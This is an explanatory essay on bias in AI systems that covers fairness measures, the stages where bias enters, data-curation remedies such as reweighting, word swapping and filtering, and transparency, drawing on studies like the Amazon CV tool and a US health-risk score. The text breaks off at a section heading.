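# Reducing bias in AI systems through data curation, transparency, supervising algorithms and human oversight

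## What is bias in an AI system, and at what points can it be reduced?

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently in a way that people judge unfair. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or disability on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large set of examples, called the training data, and applies them to new cases. Efforts to reduce bias can focus on the training data, on making the system's workings more open, on a second algorithm that checks the first, or on the people who use the system or are affected by its results.

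Some bias appears in an AI system's decisions, as when a bank's program refuses one applicant a loan and grants it to another with the same finances. Wellner (2020), in *When AI is Gender-biased*, describes a case involving the credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs and Mastercard. An entrepreneur found that his wife's credit limit was much lower than his own, although the couple filed their taxes jointly and owned everything in common. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then found that his limit was ten times his wife's. Two households are too few to establish a pattern, and neither man could see how the program had set the limits.

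An AI system can also be biased in how it portrays people, even when it doesn't deny them anything. In 2017 the magazine Quartz used Google Translate to translate a list of occupations and descriptions into English from Turkish, which has a gender-neutral pronoun. The translations used "he" for most of the professions and "she" for a few, such as nurse and nanny. They also used "he" with "hard working" and "she" with "lazy".

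In machine learning, "bias" can also mean any prior information that a system brings to a new case. This sense is neutral, and no system could generalise without some such information. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, therefore reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful bias, which they say can be identified only by its consequences. A program does the same thing mathematically when it associates flowers with pleasantness as when it associates White people's names with pleasantness.

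### Fairness measures

A fairness measure is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. Suppose a council uses a program to flag benefit claims for investigation, and 100 people in each of two groups have made a claim. Of these claims, 50 in group A and 20 in group B are wrongful, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. The program flags four in five of the wrongful claims in each group, but it also flags some honest people, who are called false positives. With these invented figures, the common measures are as follows.

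| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Flag rate: flagged people out of the whole group | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged out of all honest people | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged out of all flagged people | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged out of the whole group | 10/100 = 10% | 16/100 = 16% |

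The program is even-handed by false positive rate, because honest claimants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. But half of the people it flags in group B are honest, compared with one in five in group A. Group A fares worse on flag rate, because the program sends a larger share of its members to investigation. The false positive share, which is the proportion of a group's members who are honest but investigated anyway, is the closest of the four measures to what a community experiences. As long as base rates differ and the program makes mistakes, it cannot in general equalise all four at once.

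Where a system allocates something people want, such as a job or a loan, the opposite error, passing over qualified people, matters more. Other measures do not compare groups. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) lists individual fairness, which is whether similar people get similar treatment, and counterfactual fairness, which is whether a decision would change if only the protected attribute did. The paper calls a system biased if any widely accepted measure shows a gap for some protected attribute. That rule is easy to apply but very broad. The council's program fails it on three counts out of four, and it is hard to imagine a working system that would pass every test. The rule is therefore more useful for finding gaps to investigate than for judging whether those gaps are unfair.

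Portrayal has to be measured in other ways, because there is no correct answer to count errors against. In *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022) had language models (programs that continue a given text) write sentences from prompts containing words such as "Muslim", "Hindu" or "Jewish". A second program rated each sentence from 0.0 (negative) to 1.0 (positive). The researchers counted a model as biased if the average rating for one word was significantly higher or lower than for the others. They call this a narrow sense of "bias", and warn that the rating program is itself a language model and can introduce its own bias.

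### Where bias enters

Amazon built a program to do an initial screening of job applications by scoring CVs, found that it did not recommend women for software development jobs, and abandoned the project, according to a Reuters report that Wellner cites. Bias can enter a hiring system of this kind at nearly every stage.

The first point is the choice of problem. Whether someone is a "good candidate" can't be measured directly, so the builders of a recruitment tool must choose something measurable to stand in for it. Zou and Schiebinger (2018), in *Design AI so that it's fair*, ask whether such a tool should evaluate talent or the likelihood that a person will assimilate well into the workplace. The two could rank the same applicants quite differently. A poor stand-in does harm even when every record is accurate. Ahmad and colleagues describe a widely used American health score that estimated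 patients' needs from the cost of their care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the score understated Black patients' needs.

Bias can also come from the training data. Amazon's examples reflected its own employment history, in which most people were men, so the program in effect favored male candidates. Sometimes the skew is harder to spot. In *Gender Bias in AI. Interview with Philosopher of Technology Galit Wellner*, Rändi records Wellner's example of the Enron emails, a popular open dataset that looks like ordinary office correspondence but comes from a bankrupt company whose managers were mostly White men. Deleting the protected attribute does not solve the problem, because other variables correlated with it can act as proxies, as an address can for ethnicity.

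Training can then make the bias worse. A typical program adjusts itself to make as few errors as possible over all the examples together, and Zou and Schiebinger point out that this favours whichever group supplies most of them. If 90 of every 100 examples are men, a version of the program that misjudges 5% of men and 40% of women has an overall error rate of 8.5%, while a version that misjudges 10% of each has a rate of 10%. Ordinary training will select the first version, although nobody designed it to favour men. The usual check may well miss this, since computer scientists tend to test a program on a random sample of the same data.

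Bias can also first appear when a system is in use. In *Exploring gender biases in ML and AI academic research*, a review of 120 papers, Shrestha and Das (2022) call bias "emergent" when it arises from using a system for a purpose other than the one it was trained for. Their example is a face recognition program trained on White faces and then used on Asian ones. A CV scorer built for hiring engineers would run the same risk if the sales department used it.

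Finally, a system's outputs can become training data for later systems. If Amazon had kept its program, the people it recommended would have become part of the employment history used to train the next version. Translation already works a little like this. English texts contain about two masculine pronouns for every feminine one, down from four to one in the 1960s. Each time a translation system defaults to "he said", it adds a masculine pronoun to the web, where developers collect text to train later systems.

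Ahmad and colleagues write down such a loop for predictive policing, where a program forecasts how crime will spread over a city's districts:

new forecast = (1 − γ) × old forecast + γ × (crime recorded in the district ÷ all crime recorded)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new records get. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the first forecast puts 60% of it in one of them, perhaps because police patrolled there more heavily in the past. If patrols follow the forecast and officers record crime in proportion to patrols, the new records will also split 60 to 40, so updating on them will never correct the forecast. If extra patrols raise recorded crime more than proportionally, the gap will widen with each update.

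### Data or algorithm?

Researchers have disagreed about which of these stages is to blame for bias. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan blame the data. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space based on the words that tend to surround it, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Their test measures whether one set of words lies closer than another to pleasant terms such as "love" and "peace", and gives the difference as an effect size of at most 2. Flowers were closer to the pleasant terms than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, and typically European American names were closer than typically African American ones, with an effect size of 1.41. They also tested the names from a field experiment in which researchers sent out nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name, and the European American names drew 50% more interview offers.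 The effect size for those names was 1.50 with one list of pleasant words and 1.28 with another.

The embedding method contains no rule about race. It learns associations by counting which words occur together in text from the web. In the preprint's phrase, "bias is the regularities discovered". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the work in *Science* in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They had dropped the word "necessarily" from the preprint's title, but still concluded that ordinary text carries recoverable imprints of historic biases.

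Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked in finance before writing *Weapons of Math Destruction*, places more weight on how an algorithm's builder defines success than on the historical data it uses. When she cooks for her family, O'Neil (2025) explains, dinner is a success if the children eat vegetables. Her children would define success differently, and over the months their definition would lead to very different meals. In the Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O'Neil Weapons of Math Destruction*, she grants that the data are often biased, "but more importantly we define the objective". Zou and Schiebinger emphasise both data and algorithms. They call training data "a major driver" of bias and cite ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, of which over 45% come from the United States, home to 4% of the world's population. They also count optimising an algorithm for overall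 accuracy as a separate source of bias.

One experiment that Wellner reports seems to point to the algorithm as a source of bias, though it does not separate the algorithm's effect from that of its training data. Ali and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook and specified the same target audience for all of them. Facebook showed the advertisements for lumber work to an audience that was over 90% male, and those for janitors to one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. An earlier explanation for such skews was that other advertisers bid more for women's attention, but Ali and colleagues found that competition alone could not account for the results. The advertisers had not asked for the skew, so it must have arisen in delivery, but a delivery program that learns from users' past clicks has training data too.

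The positions are more compatible than they look. The embedding study shows that data alone can produce biased associations, but it does not rule out other causes. Better data collection would not have removed the bias in the health score, because even complete records would have measured cost rather than medical need. Wellner observes that the source of the bias makes no difference to the woman with the lower credit limit. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repair the system, however, because a remedy at one stage can leave another stage unchanged.

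### Four points of intervention

In their 2020 article *Feminist AI*, Galit Wellner, a philosopher of technology, and Tiran Rothman describe ways to reduce bias in AI systems. Robertson and colleagues, who study disability, migration and technology, summarise these as four approaches: examining and curating datasets before training; algorithmic transparency, so that people can inspect at least the technical causes of bias; "supervising" algorithms that find and mitigate bias afterwards; and review and oversight by users, particularly those whom the bias harms. Because the approaches span design and use and involve several different parties, Robertson and colleagues conclude that removing bias is always "a more-than-technical activity".

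Wellner (2022), in *Some Policy Recommendations to Fight Gender and Racial Biases in AI*, cites the same 2020 article for a list of five. Engineers use a third list, based on whether they intervene before, during or after training. Shrestha and Das call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. The three lists correspond only roughly.

| Four points | Wellner's five categories | Engineers' stage |
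|---|---|---|
| Data curation | (a) Leave gender and race out of the data | Before training |
| Transparency | (b) Transparency, including labels that document a dataset | No stage of its own |
| No separate place | (c) Anti-bias algorithms | During or after training |
| Supervising algorithm | (d) "Machine education" | Before, if it alters the data; after, if it corrects outputs |
| User review and oversight | (e) Humans in the loop | No stage of its own |

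Category (a) is much narrower than data curation, which also covers collecting, labelling, filtering and documenting data, as well as reweighting, where some examples get more influence than others. Transparency and human oversight have no stage in the engineers' division because it classifies changes to a model, and opening a system to inspection changes nothing until somebody acts on what they find. The research is similarly skewed, since 34 of the 120 papers on gender bias that Shrestha and Das reviewed proposed methods of mitigation and 8 studied users. The choice of problem, where the health score went wrong, is not among the four points. Wellner includes it under (e), since she wants people involved when developers define the problem and select the data.

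Changing the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, belongs to category (c) and is the remedy that fits the four-point scheme worst. The objective is ordinarily average error, but engineers can add a penalty for unequal results. The program then minimises average error + λ × the gap between groups, where λ sets how much the gap matters. In the hiring example above, the lopsided version had an overall error of 8.5% and a gap of 35 percentage points between women and men. With λ at 0.1, it scores 8.5 + 3.5 = 12 and the even version scores 10, so training now selects the even one. In adversarial training, another technique, a second model is trained to guess a protected attribute from the first model's output. The first model learns to predict, say, creditworthiness accurately while leaving the second unable to tell men from women. The second model resembles a supervising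 algorithm, but it operates during training, not afterwards, and a plain penalty involves no second model. Both methods require designers to decide in advance which bias to avoid. They also require accurate records of the attribute, so a company that has deleted sex from its files in the hope of being fair cannot calculate the gap.

### Two kinds of user

"User review and oversight" can refer to people in different positions. A reviewer works with a system's outputs and can accept or override them, as a recruiter does when reading a program's ranking of CVs. An affected person is someone the system produces decisions or statements about, such as a job applicant. Wellner notes that Amazon's candidates had no idea why the company had turned them down. Rejected applicants never use the system and can hardly oversee it unless someone else provides the means. The word "user" is even less clear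 on ride-hailing platforms, where passengers and drivers both use the app but the algorithm shapes the drivers' income.

Sometimes one person is in both positions. When Wellner wrote to female friends in Hebrew, WhatsApp's auto-correct sometimes changed her correct feminine forms into masculine ones, and she could see the change on the screen and reverse it. People can often see when they are misrepresented in this way, but they seldom notice a biased decision, because each person sees only their own result. The entrepreneur with the Apple card noticed something odd because he and his wife could compare their credit limits, while most people who receive a low limit have no one else's file to compare with theirs.

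## Can bias be removed by changing the training data?

Data curation takes place before a system is trained. If a system learns its bias from examples, better examples should make it fairer. Developers have tried deleting information from the data, changing how much each example counts, collecting missing data, rewriting sentences and discarding text. Most of these methods make the data more balanced, but tests of whether they also make the finished system fairer have given mixed results.

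### Deleting protected attributes

The simplest method is to delete the protected attribute from the records. This often achieves little, because other columns act as proxies for it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tried it on four public datasets. They trained a decision tree, a program that sorts records by applying a series of tests to them, once with the protected attribute and once without it. Each time, they measured how much more often the program predicted the favourable outcome for one group than for the other.

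| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |
| American census incomes | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
| Crime in American communities | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |
| Dutch census occupations | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |

In the American census data, the program had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and deleting sex made the gap slightly wider. The file still had a column that recorded whether someone was a husband or a wife. In the Dutch data, deletion roughly halved the gap. A developer can only find out what effect deletion will have by keeping a record of the protected attribute for testing.

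Developers can also delete the strongest proxies. When Kamiran and Calders did this, the gap shrank further, but accuracy fell too, because a column such as occupation helps predict both income and sex. Deleting proxies may not satisfy the law, either. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, which they cite, also forbids treating people less favourably because of a characteristic that members of their sex generally have.

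Bias is harder still to remove from free text, which has no single column to delete. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon's abandoned CV-scoring tool had learned from ten years of applicants' CVs. It marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the programs might still find other ways of sorting candidates that could prove discriminatory. The technology also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs. The team had built 500 models that each recognised some 50,000 terms, so it could hardly have checked every possible proxy by hand.

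Dastin's sources say Amazon shut the program down partly because it also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. This weakens the case as evidence that proxies make a tool impossible to repair. It is also unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

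### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts during training. Kamiran and Calders give each combination of group and outcome its own weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose an employer has records of 100 past applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. It hired 30 people from group A (50%) and 28 from group B (70%), for a total of 58.

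| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 30 | 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.348 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 34.8 |
| Group A, rejected | 30 | 0.60 × 0.42 = 0.252 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 25.2 |
| Group B, hired | 28 | 0.40 × 0.58 = 0.232 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 23.2 |
| Group B, rejected | 12 | 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 | 0.12 | 1.40 | 16.8 |

The weighted records contain 34.8 hires among 60 people in group A and 23.2 among 40 in group B, or 58% in each group. Group membership alone no longer helps predict who got the job, so proxies for it are less useful to a program trained on these records.

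For training methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the groups reach the same proportions. They also tested a blunter method that changes the recorded outcomes. In their example, employers accepted four of five men and two of five women. Relabelling one rejected woman as accepted and one accepted man as rejected brings both groups to three in five. The method relabels the people closest to the borderline to change the data as little as possible.

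Duplicating and dropping borderline records worked better than plain reweighting. With a decision tree on the American census data, it cut the gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid. For programs that output only yes or no, Kamiran and Calders show that the best possible trade-off is linear, so each equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by the same amount. Programs that output scores allow a better trade-off because the least certain predictions can be changed first.

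The meaning of the lost accuracy depends on the records. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original data, as most developers would. If those data are past hiring decisions that favoured men, the decisions of a program that stops favouring men will differ from some of the past ones, and the test will count each difference as an error. Part of the measured loss then only reflects that the program no longer repeats old discrimination. This defence does not apply to census incomes, which are facts whatever caused them.

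The formula also assumes that both groups should have the same rate of positive outcomes. It can't distinguish an employer that turned down good applicants from group A from one that had fewer qualified applicants in that group. If the groups' base rates differ, equal selection rates will generally come with unequal error rates. Employers and cities both have to make this judgement, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted the training data of a model that flagged welfare applications.

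### Collecting missing data

Weights can make a few examples count for more, but they can't add variety. A program trained on only ten photographs of darker-skinned women has just those ten to learn from, however heavily it weights them. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The error rates, which Wellner cites, reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Testing by sex alone or by skin colour alone would have shown smaller gaps, because each average would have combined darker-skinned women with a group that the programs classified more accurately.

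A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same three vendors, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The gap was therefore largely avoidable, and publicity seems to have helped considerably in closing it. New training photographs probably contributed, but the vendors could have changed their algorithms at the same time, and the audit could not separate the two effects.

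Developers usually get photographs of faces by copying them from the web without permission. In 2025 Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They also described their own characteristics, so nobody had to guess their ancestry from their appearance. Developers use FHIBE to test systems for bias and must still find training data elsewhere. ImageNet has more than a thousand times as many pictures, and collecting a training set of that size on FHIBE's terms would be very expensive.

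### Swapping words in text

Language models learn from ordinary prose, which isn't organized into fields such as sex or hiring outcome. One way to balance it is counterfactual data augmentation, in which a program copies a sentence and swaps the words that refer to a group. For example, adding "The surgeon washed her hands" alongside "The surgeon washed his hands" weakens the link between surgeons and men. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a two-sided version, which trains on both sentences, from a one-sided version, which trains only on the new one.

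Swapping gendered words is much harder in real text than in simple examples. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tried it on text in which 592,243 words referred to men or boys and 235,461 to women or girls. They measured imbalance as the distance from an even split, which here is 72% − 50% = 22 percentage points. They then compared plain swapping with a cautious version that uses a language model to check that each new sentence is grammatical and makes sense in context. A human evaluator judged 100 sentences for each version, counting a decision as correct if the swap worked or if the program had rightly left the sentence alone.

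| Attribute | Plain: imbalance removed | Plain: correct decisions | Cautious: imbalance removed | Cautious: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 44% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| Age | 85% | 23% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | 47% | 6% | 7% | 46% |

Gender is the easiest case because English sentences often include a "he" or "she" that has nothing to do with their content. Writers seldom mention someone's religion, however, unless it is relevant. For example, a sentence about an imam leading Friday prayers would become false if the imam were replaced with a Buddhist monk. Plain swapping therefore halves the religious imbalance but fills the data with nonsense, while cautious swapping barely reduces it.

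Bad swaps also weaken a model's language ability. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the swapped sentences and the model's original training text. They have a larger language model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences that are most ambiguous to the smaller model, for example the top 30%. They tested the method on five models, including BERT and GPT-2, and report that it reduced gender bias more than ordinary swapping did, without making the models less fluent. The method covers only gender, and the experiment by Görge and colleagues suggests that swapping is most likely to work for that attribute.

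### Filtering web text

Most of a language model's training text comes from the web, and developers commonly filter out abusive and low-quality text before pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from text of all kinds. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined which people's mentions are removed along with the unwanted text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, identified the people named in them, and looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million individuals. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. The table shows the results for five of the filters. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

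| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter: resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter: resemblance to recommended web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

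Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That holds for the Shutterstock list and for profanity-check, which removed Western women at about four times the rate of Western men, but not for the quality filters, which removed far more text overall and removed men at a higher rate. Women made up 21.5% of the named people before filtering. By the figures above, their share would fall to about 21.2% with the Shutterstock list and rise to about 24.7% with the last quality filter. The method also counts only people prominent enough to have an entry in the database, so it shows little about what happens to text that ordinary members of a group write. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that toxicity filters may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. A model would then have fewer chances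 to learn that the dialect is normal speech.

Filtering toxic text out of training data can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. Görge and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened to models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), although the models did produce less abuse. This matters for any company that wants to use the same model as a moderator. A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), examines pretraining filters together with guardrails, which screen a model's outputs.

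Developers can also choose their sources from the start and leave out most of the web. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a Dutch language model. The team avoided Reddit and took only a small, openly licensed part of Common Crawl, preferring sources that someone had already moderated or edited. They "hope to reduce" bias in this way, and their caution is justified because moderated text can be biased too. The corpus also includes digitised works from Dutch archives that are at least 100 years old. Copyright doesn't prevent their use, but many of them will contain the outdated opinions that the team wanted to avoid on the web.

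### Documenting datasets

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions about it. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed the idea, wanted creators to explain why they made the dataset, whom it represents, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented and which uses to avoid. Other researchers have designed a shorter "nutrition label", modelled on those on food packets. Documentation is meant to help the next developer choose data well, but it doesn't change the data itself. For example, a label on the Enron emails could warn developers about the company and the managers they came from.

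Datasheets work only if developers fill them in properly. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets. They found that the introduction of datasheets led to a first wave of detailed reports, but that newer reports follow the template's format while describing their filters in very general terms. The report on Google's Gemma model describes the filters for harmful or low-quality content only as "heuristics and model-based classifiers". Reports on ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any filter for harmful content. Outsiders cannot tell from these reports which groups a filter removed from the data.

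### Does balanced text produce a less biased model?

Görge and colleagues also tested whether their rebalanced text made models less biased. They fine-tuned three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which means they briefly trained each one further on a smaller collection of text. They had removed strongly stereotyped sentences from this text and swapped gendered words. Earlier studies had mostly compared a fine-tuned model with the original, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the balanced text from the effect of extra training. Görge and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each model on the same kind of text without debiasing.

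The table shows their results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns show scores on standard bias tests, where 0 is ideal. The other two come from a test in which the model completes sentences about stereotypically male or female jobs. An unbiased model would score 50% on both.

| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias | BBQ (gender) | Male words for "male" jobs | Female words for "female" jobs |
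|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −4.75 | 0.112 | 79% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on original text | −1.16 | 0.016 | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on balanced text (cautious swaps) | −1.55 | 0.077 | 53% | 74% |

Further training on the balanced text improved the model's results on both standard tests, but further training on the original text, with its stereotypes and imbalance, improved them more. The improvement on these tests therefore seems to come mainly from the extra training. Balancing did have a real effect on the job sentences, where the model almost stopped preferring male words for "male" jobs. It also became slightly more likely to use female words for "female" jobs. The researchers had made new sentences only for the under-represented group, so the model saw more women in every role and nothing that would weaken its association between women and traditionally female work. The smallest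 model overcorrected, going from using male words for "male" jobs 64% of the time to using female words for them 65% of the time.

This experiment tests a late correction, which is harder than starting with good data. The models had already learned from vastly more text than the 18.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) used for fine-tuning. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on balanced text from the beginning might avoid the bias. Few people can check this, because retraining a model for every candidate mixture of data is often infeasible, as Frauen and colleagues note. The favourable results for context-rich swapping also need some caution, because Parihar and colleagues compared their models with untouched ones and with other debiasing methods, but they list no baseline fine-tuned on the same text without swaps.

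A lower score on a bias test may also mean that the bias has become harder to see. Görge and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tokpo and others, which found that swapping words often hides a model's bias without resolving it, and has little effect once developers adapt the model to a practical task. For example, a model that has learned to treat "he" and "she" alike could still rate a CV that mentions netball below one that mentions rugby, and a test that only swaps pronouns would not detect this.

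Training a model on ways to avoid bias may work better than removing bias from its training data. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) took five techniques that psychologists have used to reduce stereotyped thinking in people and turned them into procedures for language models. They delivered these procedures as worked examples in the prompt, as extra training data, and as instructions for the model to revise its own answer. Across three models and five bias tests, training combined with revision and revision alone worked best. The lowest average bias was 2%, with 90% accuracy on reasoning tasks, and the procedures also reduced kinds of bias that they had not covered, by up to 14.8%. These results are better than those from balanced text, but revision alone doesn't change the training data.

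### When the program predicts the wrong thing

Balancing the training data can't help when a program has learned to predict the wrong quantity. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which studied the American health score that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of care. That cost was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because Black patients had less access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

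None of the methods above would have solved this, because the cost records were accurate. Reweighting could have given more Black patients a high score, but the program would still have ranked patients within each group by cost and passed over very ill people who rarely saw a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the program's manufacturer to change the target to a combination of cost and health. This reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same score as white patients. The hospital already had the necessary data, but recognizing that cost and need were different required knowledge of how Americans get medical care.

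Another organisation's system can also introduce skew when an organisation's own data is in good order. Ali and colleagues (2019) advertised eleven jobs on Facebook, and the advertisements reached skewed audiences that nobody had asked for. They made five versions of each advertisement. Four showed a worker who varied by gender and race, and the fifth showed no person. Wellner reports that all five versions of the lumber advertisement went to an audience that was mostly male and over 70% White. An employer in this position could train its CV scorer on perfectly balanced records and still receive applications mainly from White men, which would then go into its next training set. The employer can't correct the data from which Facebook's delivery program learns, though Facebook might be able to.

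### Who supplies the categories and labels

Every method in this section requires someone to decide which groups exist and who belongs to them. Görge and colleagues divided people into two genders, three age bands and five religions, partly for practicality, as they acknowledge. People who are non-binary, Sikh or atheist do not appear in these categories, so balancing the data across them will not help those people. The method also handles one attribute at a time, whereas a 2021 experiment by Liam Magee and colleagues with the language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo looked at combinations. Görge and colleagues used a language model to classify sentences as stereotypes. Human annotators checked samples of its output, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly involve the stereotyped groups.

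The people who label training data rarely choose the categories. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) explains that annotators' judgements shape which values a model learns, but a project manager or client usually decides which values to prioritise. Underpaid women of colour in the global South do more and more of this labelling, according to *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020). Members of a group that a system treats badly may well have labelled its data without any say in the categories.

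Leavy and colleagues want the people whom a system may affect to help design, curate and test it. They also make the stronger claim that data about people can never be neutral, and that a curator always chooses a view of the world for the system to pass on. Görge's categories support this claim, since their list of religions left some people out and any other list would have too. But some datasets are still better than others. A gap in error rates between 34.7% and 0.8% is a defect on almost any view of the world, and the vendors narrowed it without first agreeing on what race is. Outside knowledge matters most where people dispute the meaning of a label, such as "stereotype", "good candidate" or "in need of care".

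Better data about a minority can also harm it. Leavy and colleagues cite a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, "Beijing's Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces", as an example of unethical data collection in the name of balance. They also quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who questions what it means to be "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations". Wellner complains that darker-skinned women will wait longest at automated border gates because the machines fail to recognise them. Reliable recognition will shorten their wait, but it will also make it easier for the police to follow them through a city.

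Consent resolves only part of this objection. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people do not know their writing is used to train language models. Asking each of them would be nearly impossible. FHIBE's participants did consent, and they can withdraw their consent. But a developer needs a certain number of people from each group to estimate an error rate reliably, however small the group is. For a small minority, that number may be a large fraction of the group, and the fewer people share a combination of characteristics, the easier it is to identify the person behind each record.

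## Does seeing how an algorithm works reveal its bias?

Unlike data curation, which changes what a system learns, transparency changes only what people can find out about the system, in the hope that someone who sees a bias will correct it. De Laat (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that anyone who calls for transparency should say what an organisation must disclose and to whom. The recipient could be the public, the people a decision affects, or an oversight body such as a regulator. The word "transparency" covers at least four practices, which expose different biases to different people.

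| What the organisation opens | Bias it can expose | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Its code | Hand-written rules about a group; a badly chosen quantity to predict | Programmers |
| Its design choices and data | A badly chosen quantity to predict; missing groups; known gaps in error rates | People who know the field, buyers, journalists |
| The reasons for a single decision | Direct use of a protected attribute; mistakes in someone's file | The affected person, the reviewer |
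| The system itself, for outside testing | Gaps between groups, including those that arise through proxies | Researchers, regulators, journalists |

### Published code

Programmers write the code of a machine-learning system, but training produces the numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The code of a credit model may do little more than multiply each fact about an applicant by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a pass mark. The weights are stored in a separate file, and the same code can produce fair weights from one set of records and unfair weights from another. Wellner therefore considers code unlikely to reveal biases and would rather examine the procedures before and after development.

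Code shows which quantity the program learns to predict. A programmer who read the code of the American health score would probably have seen that it predicted the cost of care, though it might have taken a doctor to see why that was a problem.

Some developers also publish a model's weights. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can find a bias by reading them, but outsiders can use them to run, test and alter the model. Developers are less willing to disclose what data they trained the model on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable "open" releases, none of which included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

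### Design choices

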